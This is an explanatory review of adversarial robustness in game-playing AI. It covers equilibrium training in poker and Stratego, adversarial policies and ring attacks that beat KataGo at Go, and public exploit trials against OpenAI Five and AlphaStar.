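The match lasted 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017. Libratus won by 147 mbb a hand and beat each of the four professionals individually. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* puts the winning margin at $1,766,250 in chips. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. But they could calculate exact exploitability only in the smaller games, and the match does not measure how much a perfect opponent would win from Libratus.

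Brown and Sandholm's tests against another program, Baby Tartanian8, give a further reason not to rely on match results. The blueprint alone lost to it by 8 mbb a hand. After they removed actions that the blueprint rarely used in the later rounds, it won by 18. The margins of error were too wide for these two results alone to show an improvement, but Brown and Sandholm say that such changes generally help against programs that do not adapt. The changes also make a strategy more predictable, and therefore more exploitable. The full version of Libratus did not use them in the later rounds.

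### Training that aims for an equilibrium

Neural networks can learn games with hidden information through self-play, but ordinary self-play may never settle on a strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if two copies favour rock, training pushes them towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, notes that the average of these strategies can approach the equilibrium while the latest one keeps circling it. Developers normally keep only the latest network, which may be easy to exploit.

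An older remedy, fictitious play, repeatedly trains a best response to the average of all earlier strategies. It is slow because every round requires a new training run. DeepMind used a related method, league training, for a StarCraft II program.

A simpler remedy is regularisation, which penalises a strategy for moving too far from a reference strategy. In the version that Rudolph and colleagues describe, each update maximises

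expected winnings − α × (distance from the reference) − (1/η) × (distance from the previous strategy)

The number α sets how strongly the reference pulls on the network's strategy, and a smaller η forces smaller steps. A reference that chooses every action equally often keeps the network from always playing rock. In most games, though, such a reference is not an equilibrium, so a constant pull toward it leaves some exploitability. *NashDreamer* (2026) compares this fixed reference, which leads only to an approximate equilibrium, with a method that periodically replaces the reference with the current strategy and provably converges to an equilibrium.

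Rudolph and colleagues compared seven training methods in over 7,000 runs on five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have millions of decision points but are small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly. The specialised methods, including one based on replacing the reference, did not outperform general-purpose methods with well-chosen settings. A proof of convergence therefore gave no advantage within the training time available. The researchers suspect that earlier studies underrated the general methods partly because those studies relied on matches between programs.

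Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, found a weakness in references that treat all actions equally. In one of their games, a player must steer across a grid to a square marked rock, paper or scissors, and forfeits if time runs out. Most sequences of moves lead to a forfeit, so such a reference pulls the network towards forfeiting. They instead used a moving average of the network's own weights as the reference, which stopped pulling the network towards forfeits as it learned to reach the squares. Their method reached low exploitability within 2 million steps, while one of the standard methods made no progress for about 7 million. It produced less exploitable networks than the other methods in most of the games they tested, but did no better in plain rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs.

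A moving reference can also fall too far behind. Savcı found that a reference replaced every 200 updates led to an exploitable strategy in 10 of 40 runs, while a running average at its usual setting did so in none. But over the full range of settings, the two failed about equally often, so the running average's advantage is that its usual setting is safer.

Longer games are harder because a network may rarely reach the situations it needs to learn. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports low exploitability in such games after changing where training games begin. This change could bias the equilibrium the network learned, so the researchers had to add a correction.

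Some of these ideas already work at a much larger scale. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 hidden pieces. Its developers used strong regularisation early in self-play and weaker regularisation later, added search during play, and spent only a few thousand dollars on training. *Student of Games* (2021) found that both more training and more search reduced exploitability in a small poker game. Stratego and Go are too large for anyone to measure exploitability exactly. In Go, researchers have instead trained opponents to beat one particular program and used their winnings as a lower bound on its exploitability.

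## Go: a simple pattern that defeats superhuman programs

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move in the middle of the board, which AlphaGo answered badly. He had no method he could repeat, and he lost the fifth game. Even the best players almost never beat later programs in ordinary play. In 2022, however, researchers trained a program that beat one of these programs in nearly every game, using a strategy simple enough for a person to copy.

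### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe for good, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it cannot avoid capture.

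A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second. When people play, they agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs usually play under stricter rules without this agreement. In the experiments below, a dead stone came off at the end only if the stones around it were so secure that their owner could pass forever without losing them. Any other dead stone stayed on the board, and the empty area around it counted for neither player.

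Another rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. This stops players from capturing and recapturing the same stones forever.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues targeted it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) because it was the strongest publicly available program. They estimated that its network plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human with more than about 128 search visits per move.

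The researchers wanted to train an adversarial policy, which is a strategy for defeating one particular system and may be weak against other opponents. They froze KataGo's weights and had a much smaller network, the adversary, play against it repeatedly. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but the attack did not use its weights.

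In self-play, a program's look-ahead search uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which is reasonable because the opponent is a copy. The adversary was playing against KataGo, so its search had to work differently. When it reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it drew a move from the probabilities that KataGo's network gave. This predicts KataGo correctly when KataGo plays without search. It is less accurate when KataGo does search, but simulating KataGo's full search at each of those positions would have taken far too much computation.

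A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo and so gets little guidance from the results. The researchers therefore first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved to a later version once it was winning more than half its games. The adversary could also learn something from its losses, because KataGo's training method has the network predict details such as which player will own each point.

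### The pass attack

Training the first adversary took about 20 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics chip running for a day. This was 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search.

The adversary won by taking one corner of the board and scattering stones over the rest, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. KataGo got no points for the areas that still had stray stones in them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move before passing, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 134 points on average, but it then passed and lost by about 86.

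A human opponent would have agreed that the stray stones were dead, and KataGo would have won easily. But KataGo made a real mistake under the rules in force. Some people suspected that it was following human conventions, but the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and it had trained on the rules they used. Its developer, David Wu, estimated that between a few percent and 20% of its training games used those rules. The mistake was about when to stop playing, so it is little evidence of how well KataGo fights for the board.

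A small amount of search made KataGo much harder to beat. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits a move, and the adversary could no longer win once KataGo used 32.

The researchers also wrote a rule into KataGo's code that forbade it to pass while it had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But the rule also eventually forced KataGo to play in areas that both players should leave alone. In these areas, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever player moves first loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the altered KataGo, although it lost to the original version.

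### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place, gradually increasing KataGo's search to 131,072 visits a move. The new adversary learned a different strategy, which they called the cyclic attack because it captures a group that forms a closed ring.

A Go expert on the team analysed one of the adversary's games. The adversary played poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its winning chance passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group that any strong player would call dead. From move 74 it used those stones as bait. KataGo's stones closed around them and joined up into a ring, while the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time before move 189, but it played elsewhere and lost both the ring and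 the game.

Even a person who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then fell sharply just before the capture, often only one move before.

More search weakened this attack but did not stop it. The adversary, using 600 visits a move, won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and had no passing rule, so the attack did not depend on that rule. In tests of 50 games each, it won 82% when KataGo used a million visits and 72% when it used ten million. At ten million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on expensive home computers.

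These results show that more search helps KataGo, but slowly. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. It captured the ring about 6 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it when KataGo used little search, and about 8 moves after when KataGo used ten million visits. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and found that it still chose a losing move in all five with a billion visits.

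The win rates against high search may even understate how well the attack works. In five of its nine losses to KataGo at a million visits, the adversary had trapped a ring but let it escape because its own search wrongly predicted KataGo's reply. When the researchers had it also simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions.

This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues estimate is 14% of what KataGo's training took. A later estimate by some of the same researchers, which counts KataGo's training more fully, puts it at 10%. A version of the adversary with about half as much training won 94% of its games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

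### A strategy that loses to a novice

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played against both adversaries and won every game. The cyclic adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Game theorists call this circular pattern non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors. The novice's win shows that the adversary beat KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness, since a program that was better at Go would have beaten the novice too.

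The comparison is flawed because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies when its opponent was a person, as the researchers note on *Human games*, their page of these matches. They doubted that better predictions would have changed the outcome, because the strategy often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

Earlier research had suggested that games like Go become less circular as players improve. If so, self-play would be a good way to remove weaknesses, and a strong program would have few that only a weak player could exploit. The cyclic adversary is a clear exception, and its results give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

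### Other programs and a human player

The researchers then tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Those rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves, and the best humans almost never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, adapted better than the adversary program did. He studied its games and then used its strategy without help from a computer. He first placed a group for the program to surround, then surrounded the resulting ring and secured the capture before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo player that someone else had set up, which was then the strongest program available there. He also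 beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move.

Pelrine then beat the KGS program despite giving it a handicap of nine stones, which were on the board before the game began. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with such a start would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

Other players used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' collection of games and results, also lists Golaxy. The attack therefore does not rely on an exact sequence of moves or on details of KataGo's weights. Someone could learn it against a free program, then use it against one whose code is secret.

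### Adding rings to KataGo's training

Wu started working on a fix in December 2022. He chose positions from the adversary's games and added variations in which the same ring had more or fewer liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions, so the network had to learn how such fights end. This method is called adversarial training, and developers also use it to protect language models. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo when KataGo used 32 visits.

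Wang and colleagues responded by training their adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired versions. It then won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. It still captured rings, but they now formed near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023. By then, KataGo's developer had added rings discovered by online players to the training data, which raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. After further training, the cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against this network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, which suggests that KataGo's extra training had left fewer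 ways to attack it.

A second adversary began from an early version of the first, before it had learned about rings, and found a different attack. In this "gift attack", KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one back. The rule against repeating a position makes the recapture illegal, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had no reason to do this, because its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids, and giving up the stones would not have helped even without the rule. The gift adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

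The attack's win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo without search, but failed every time at 256 and 512 visits. He suggests that it works only when KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find the reply that punishes it, which is always only a few moves away. In the cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come much further ahead of the capture, so the attacker can hide it from a deeper search.

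In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the program's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which built larger, longer rings. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training it from an existing adversary took an additional 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of what KataGo's training had used by then.

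Pelrine could also copy these newer cyclic attacks. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the narrow version from 2023 when KataGo used 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Each of these repairs stopped the attack it targeted, so repeating the process might eventually leave none. Tseng and colleagues tried this over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary, a far larger share than in Wu's training, and the rest against itself so that it would not forget how to play normally.

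KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained with, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But it rarely won 100% of them, even though the adversaries otherwise played very badly.

The last adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had used 26% as much computing power as the program it beat. All of these adversaries captured rings, but the group inside the ring ranged from tiny to large, and the ring's position varied between the corner and the centre. People can defend against all of them by capturing the group inside the ring before they lose the ring, but KataGo did not learn a defence that carried over as easily from one shape to another.

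The researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo, which is closer to what an outside attacker would face. One left many of its own stones open to capture while it built a long, winding ring. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, using 5% as much compute as KataGo. The other passed on its first few moves and still won 91%. At 4,096 visits, their win rates fell to 4% and 5%. The original adversary had beaten the unrepaired KataGo 97% of the time at that level, so the nine rounds made new attacks harder to find.

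The two new adversaries did not win mainly by searching more than KataGo. Both used 600 visits against KataGo's 512, but when the researchers reduced the adversaries' search to 64 visits, these two and the gift adversary still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

The defence also weakened KataGo so that the final version lost 66% of its games to the one it had started from, although it was still far stronger than any human. Across the nine rounds, training adversaries to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training KataGo to resist them took 282. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a faster way of producing varied attacks might eventually make the method work.

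### Replacing the convolutional network

KataGo and the other programs known to lose to the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks. Each layer of a convolutional network processes a point using mainly the points right around it, so information from farther away takes many layers to arrive. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can combine information from any two parts of the board in a single layer. If convolution causes the problem, a transformer might avoid it.

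Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, a type of transformer for images and grids. It learned entirely from self-play, so it could not pick up mistakes from KataGo's games. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening.

The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine found the transformer the easiest of the programs to beat with a ring.

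The table gives the main results from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues. The last column shows an adversary's total training, including that of any earlier version it started from, as a share of the training of the program it attacked.

| Program attacked | Type of attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
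| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring | 10,000,000 | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained, ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained, ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained, ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
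| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary, ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary, winding ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained, ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's row looks very different because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with 21,681 for the 2022 KataGo. Training the adversary further against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, or about 73% of the transformer's own training. The attacks on KataGo took a much smaller share of their target's training compute.

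### Why the programs misjudge rings

Wu suggested that the network estimates a group's safety by passing information about liberties from stone to stone. In most groups the connections branch out and end. In a ring, the information travels back to where it started, and the network does not detect that it has already counted those liberties. It counts them again, so it rates the ring as much safer than it is.

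Wang and colleagues found evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring without changing which groups were safe or who was winning. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The internal signals also differed strongly in a few parts of one layer, and Wu's extra training had changed those same parts. These findings fit repeated counting, but other mistakes about rings could produce the same results.

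The transformer had the same weakness. In a test position on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance dropped to 1.7%. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the error, since the transformer doesn't use it. Repeated counting remains a possible cause, because a transformer can process the whole board at once but may still learn to evaluate groups piece by piece if that works in nearly all its training games.

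Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better. They doubt that a few more layers would be enough, because their program still lost to the cyclic attack on 13-by-13 boards, where there is less to track. It also became more vulnerable to the original adversary as training made it stronger.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play, the way these programs learn, a likely cause of the weakness. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play seldom corrects the network's judgement of them. The methods that poker and Stratego programs use to approach an equilibrium might expose such mistakes, but the researchers did not try them on Go.

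Self-play explains why rings were missing from the training games, but it does not fully explain why adding them failed to solve the problem. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played many games against opponents that built rings, and it still lost to new kinds of ring. A ring can be large or small, and the group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also have to race an outside group for liberties. These features can combine to produce many different fights, and the network seems to have learned some of them separately without learning a general rule. This suggests a broader weakness in how neural networks generalise, but the experiments cannot separate that weakness from the effects of self-play, because every program tested learned mainly by self-play.

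The choice of network still makes some difference. ResTNet, a hybrid that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, roughly halved the error in recognising rings. In positions from 24 of the original adversary's games, it cut the attack's chance of success from about 70% to 24%. It was also slightly stronger in normal play. But this test used an existing attack, and Wu's extra training had also done well against existing attacks before new adversaries beat it.

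### KataGo in 2026 and a win without the ring

KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to the update log on KataGo's training website, version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official release to support them, and the new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. In late August the developers began using transformers to generate new self-play games, and in September they reported that training problems were probably still limiting the networks. The log doesn't include results against cyclic attacks. The experiment with the smaller transformer suggests that switching to transformers will not be enough to stop these attacks, though KataGo's networks have had far more training, including on years of games with rings.

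In the same month as that release, the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, for years the world's top-rated player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap. He apparently did not use a ring or any other known exploit. The result surprised many followers of the game, who had thought KataGo was too far ahead of any human to lose with such a small handicap. Three games are too few to measure KataGo's lead accurately.

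Shin won by playing Go extremely well, but he still needed a two-stone head start and lost once. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten an older KataGo while giving it nine stones. The two matches used different versions and conditions, but those differences are unlikely to explain the eleven-stone gap, most of which came from Pelrine knowing about the ring.

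## Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs opened to human challengers

OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs that beat professionals at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, then let the public play against them. People looked for weaknesses in these programs without the help Pelrine had in Go, where he learned the ring attack by studying a program that had already found it.

### Why self-play misses strategies

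In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and collects gold to buy items. Small units called creeps, which no player controls, march towards the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. A program makes about 20,000 decisions in a typical game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

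StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players, who gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports about 10^26 possible choices at each step. In both StarCraft II and Dota 2, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings.

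Unlike KataGo, the Dota and StarCraft programs had no look-ahead search. Their networks chose each action directly from the observations so far, so no search could correct a network's mistake before the program acted on it.

Self-play also explores these games poorly. Suppose a StarCraft program has learned to fight well with ground units. Flying units might work better, but only if the program puts up the right buildings, produces the units and uses them skilfully. Its first attempts will lose, so training pushes it back to ground units. Vinyals and colleagues consider it highly improbable that random experiments would hit on the whole sequence, which takes thousands of steps. If neither copy of the program builds flying units, it also gets no practice against them.

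### A Dota bot that professionals could not beat

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played one-on-one matches. In August 2017 it beat several professionals, including the former world champion Dendi. Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, lost to it 6–0 and called it unbeatable, according to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017).

A few days earlier, a professional called Pajkatt had won one game out of three against the bot. He bought a magic wand, which restores health, much earlier than players normally do, lured the bot into a fight, and healed himself. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never trained against an early wand because the programmers' list of item combinations for self-play didn't include one. They added the combination and continued training.

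OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the annual Dota championship, and invited people to beat it by any means. Challengers played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. In creep pulling, the player waited where the bot's creeps appeared and drew each new group into a chase, until dozens were following the player around the map. With the bot's creeps gone from their usual path, the player's own creeps could gradually destroy the bot's defensive tower.

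Another method used two items that made the player's hero faster than the bot's, allowing an early kill. The third required a player to land three to five difficult attacks in quick succession at the start. Several highly rated players managed this, but it relied more on skill than on a trick. Some tricks failed, including one player's attempt to distract the bot with the units that deliver items.

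OpenAI thought it could fix these problems as it had fixed the wand problem, by adding the missing situations to training. But it had already moved on to the full game, where it did not regard such tactics as exploits. Its post does not give the share of games the public won, so it is unclear how reliably each method worked.

### OpenAI Five against the internet

The program for the full game, OpenAI Five, used five copies of one network, each controlling a hero. In training, it played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The programmers also randomised the heroes and their item purchases, because they thought the program needed varied training games to cope with the range of human strategies. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champion team, OG, by two games to none.

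When it announced that result, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that people could exploit its one-against-one bot and said it did not know how exploitable OpenAI Five was. To find out, it let anyone play against the program from 18 to 21 April, in a trial called Arena. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them (99.4%), and 29 teams won the other 42.

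The win rate includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes before play began. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. People mostly gave up when losing, so the abandoned games make little difference to the win rate.

The losses were unevenly spread. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) and GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* both report that one team won ten games. They differ slightly on how many other teams won more than once, but by OpenAI's totals, the other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

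Ten wins by one team cannot plausibly be luck. If every team had the same chance of winning each game, that chance would be 42/7,257, or about 0.6%. The teams played 2.3 games each on average, but even if all 3,193 had played 50 each, the chance that any of them would win ten or more would be about one in a billion. The successful team must have been much better than the rest at beating this program.

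OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate depended on which teams happened to play it. If a single team had a method that won half its games, the average would hardly move, but if every team copied that method, the win rate would fall to about 50% without any change to the program. A repeated winner is therefore the best place to look for a gap, although exceptional skill could also explain ten wins, and the totals cannot separate skill from a trick. GamesBeat reports that 63% of the players who beat the program held the game's highest rank.

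Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that Dota players had worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses but had not found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. The results support him on that point, since many more than 29 teams would probably have won if someone had found and shared a trick as simple as creep pulling.

The Arena results are weaker evidence against exploits that take longer to find or learn, because Arena lasted a little over three days and OpenAI retired the program from competition afterwards. Arena also covered only part of the game, because the program supported 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

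OpenAI Five beat 99.4% of human challengers, but it was far from unbeatable. OpenAI trained a second program, called Rerun, for two months using the final version of its code, and Rerun won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Nobody had trained Rerun to target OpenAI Five's weaknesses, so it probably won by being better at Dota.

### MaNa's raids on AlphaStar

DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in December 2018. TLO was not playing his usual race, or type of army. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement of the results, explains that the program could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. The two men also faced a different version of the program in every game, so they could not use what they had learned about one version against it later.

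AlphaStar's control of its units probably hid some of its weaknesses too, because a program that controls battles well enough can win before its strategic mistakes matter. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, compared recordings of these games with professional matches. In every win against MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second burst of nearly 500 actions a minute or more. The professionals he examined usually peaked at 200 to 350 during combat, and some of their actions had nothing to do with the fighting.

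MaNa played another game live on 24 January 2019, against a new version of DeepMind's AlphaStar that had trained for seven days. This version had to move a camera and could see details only of what was on its screen. According to The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, AlphaStar had a large army on its way to MaNa's base when MaNa flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base and began doing minor damage. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to deal with them. As soon as the army got home, MaNa flew his units away, and when the army set out again, he brought them back.

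A human player would have left a few defenders at home or ignored the raid and attacked. AlphaStar kept bringing its army back, which delayed its attack and gave MaNa time to build a stronger army. AlphaStar's army consisted mainly of one kind of unit, the Stalker. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and a powerful force of Immortals, which are strong against Stalkers.

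Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss. The camera may have made it harder for AlphaStar to handle events in two places at once, the program may have needed more training, or every version may have had the same flaw, which MaNa took six games to find. He thinks the first two matter most. The version that lost had trained for about as long as the agents that played TLO, and those agents lost 94% of their internal games at DeepMind against the ones that beat MaNa. But he doesn't rule out the third explanation, because players who later met AlphaStar online reported similar mistakes. AlphaStar made the same mistake several times in this game, but one game isn't enough to settle the question.

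### Training opponents to find weaknesses

Vinyals and colleagues describe a later version of DeepMind's AlphaStar that used league training, in which many versions of a program train against one another and some are trained to expose the others' weaknesses. Libratus's developers used its human opponents' play to identify which gaps to repair overnight, whereas league training is a way to search for gaps during training.

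All the networks started by learning to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games. This gave them a range of strategies they were unlikely to find by themselves. In a shorter training experiment without any human data, the program earned a rating of 149, below the 418 of the easiest opponent built into StarCraft II. With full use of human data, it reached 1,540.

The league then trained three kinds of agent, and regularly saved frozen copies of them as opponents:

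- Main agents, one for each of the game's three races, are the programs that DeepMind wanted to use. They try to beat every other player in the league.
- Main exploiters play against the main agents and look for ways to beat them.
- League exploiters play against all the saved copies and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

A main agent played 35% of its games against the latest main agents and 50% against saved players of all kinds. The remaining 15% were against its old versions that it could no longer beat and against earlier main exploiters. In the 50%, the league chose the harder opponents more often. If w is the agent's win rate against a saved player, the chance of choosing that player is proportional to

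(1 − w)^p

where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent always beats 99 saved players and always loses to one. Its average win rate is 99%, and if the league chose opponents equally often, it would meet the one it cannot beat in only 1% of these games. Under the formula, the other 99 have a weight of zero, so it would meet that opponent every time. The formula thus moves training away from average performance and towards the worst case among the opponents in the league.

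A main exploiter usually needs easier opponents at first, so while it wins fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agent, it trains against earlier versions, most often those it beats about half the time. When it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter's weights to those of the network that imitated people. The exploiter then trains again to find another weakness.

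Like the adversary that beat KataGo, an exploiter can beat its target and still be weak against other players. Vinyals and colleagues counted the league's rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beats the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 involving main agents alone.

### What exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters in a simplified setting with one map, one race and less training. They rated the main agents by their results against a fixed set of test opponents. They also compared whole leagues, using each league's best mixture of players against the other. A higher score on this second measure means a league can exploit others without being easy to exploit itself.

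| Agents in the league | Rating of main agents | Score of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three kinds | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped on both measures. The choice of past opponents also mattered, though its effect was less clear from the overall ratings. Plain self-play produced an agent rated 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for self-play combined with the harder past opponents. But during training, the plain self-play agent's average win rate against whichever of its earlier versions was hardest to beat was only 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* post from October 2019 calls this problem forgetting.

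In the full training run, the main exploiters became less successful over time, and the main agents improved against 17 strategies kept out of their training. Vinyals and colleagues reasonably took both results as signs of growing robustness. But the exploiters may also have failed because they had too little time to train, since they repeatedly restarted from the imitation network and the main agents never did.

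All these test opponents were programs from DeepMind's training, and some of those used to calculate the ratings came from a full league with exploiters. The tests therefore show that exploiters protect a program against the kinds of strategy that such training discovers. A person may try something different, as new adversaries did against KataGo after its nine rounds of training. Training new opponents from outside the league against the finished AlphaStar would have tested this more closely, but Vinyals and colleagues do not describe doing so.

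### A public trial that discouraged exploits

In the summer of 2019, DeepMind put AlphaStar on the European servers of Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service. It played under stricter speed limits and used the in-game camera throughout. The final version won 61 of 90 games against opponents chosen by the normal matching system, which pairs players of similar strength. Its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked human players.

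AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but were not told which games were against the program. The anonymity made the rating fairer, because people played as they normally would. It also kept them from returning to the same program with a plan to beat it, as the Arena players had tried to do. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that games played under these conditions do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. DeepMind ended the test of an intermediate version when players worked out which account it was using, and spread the final version's games over several accounts.

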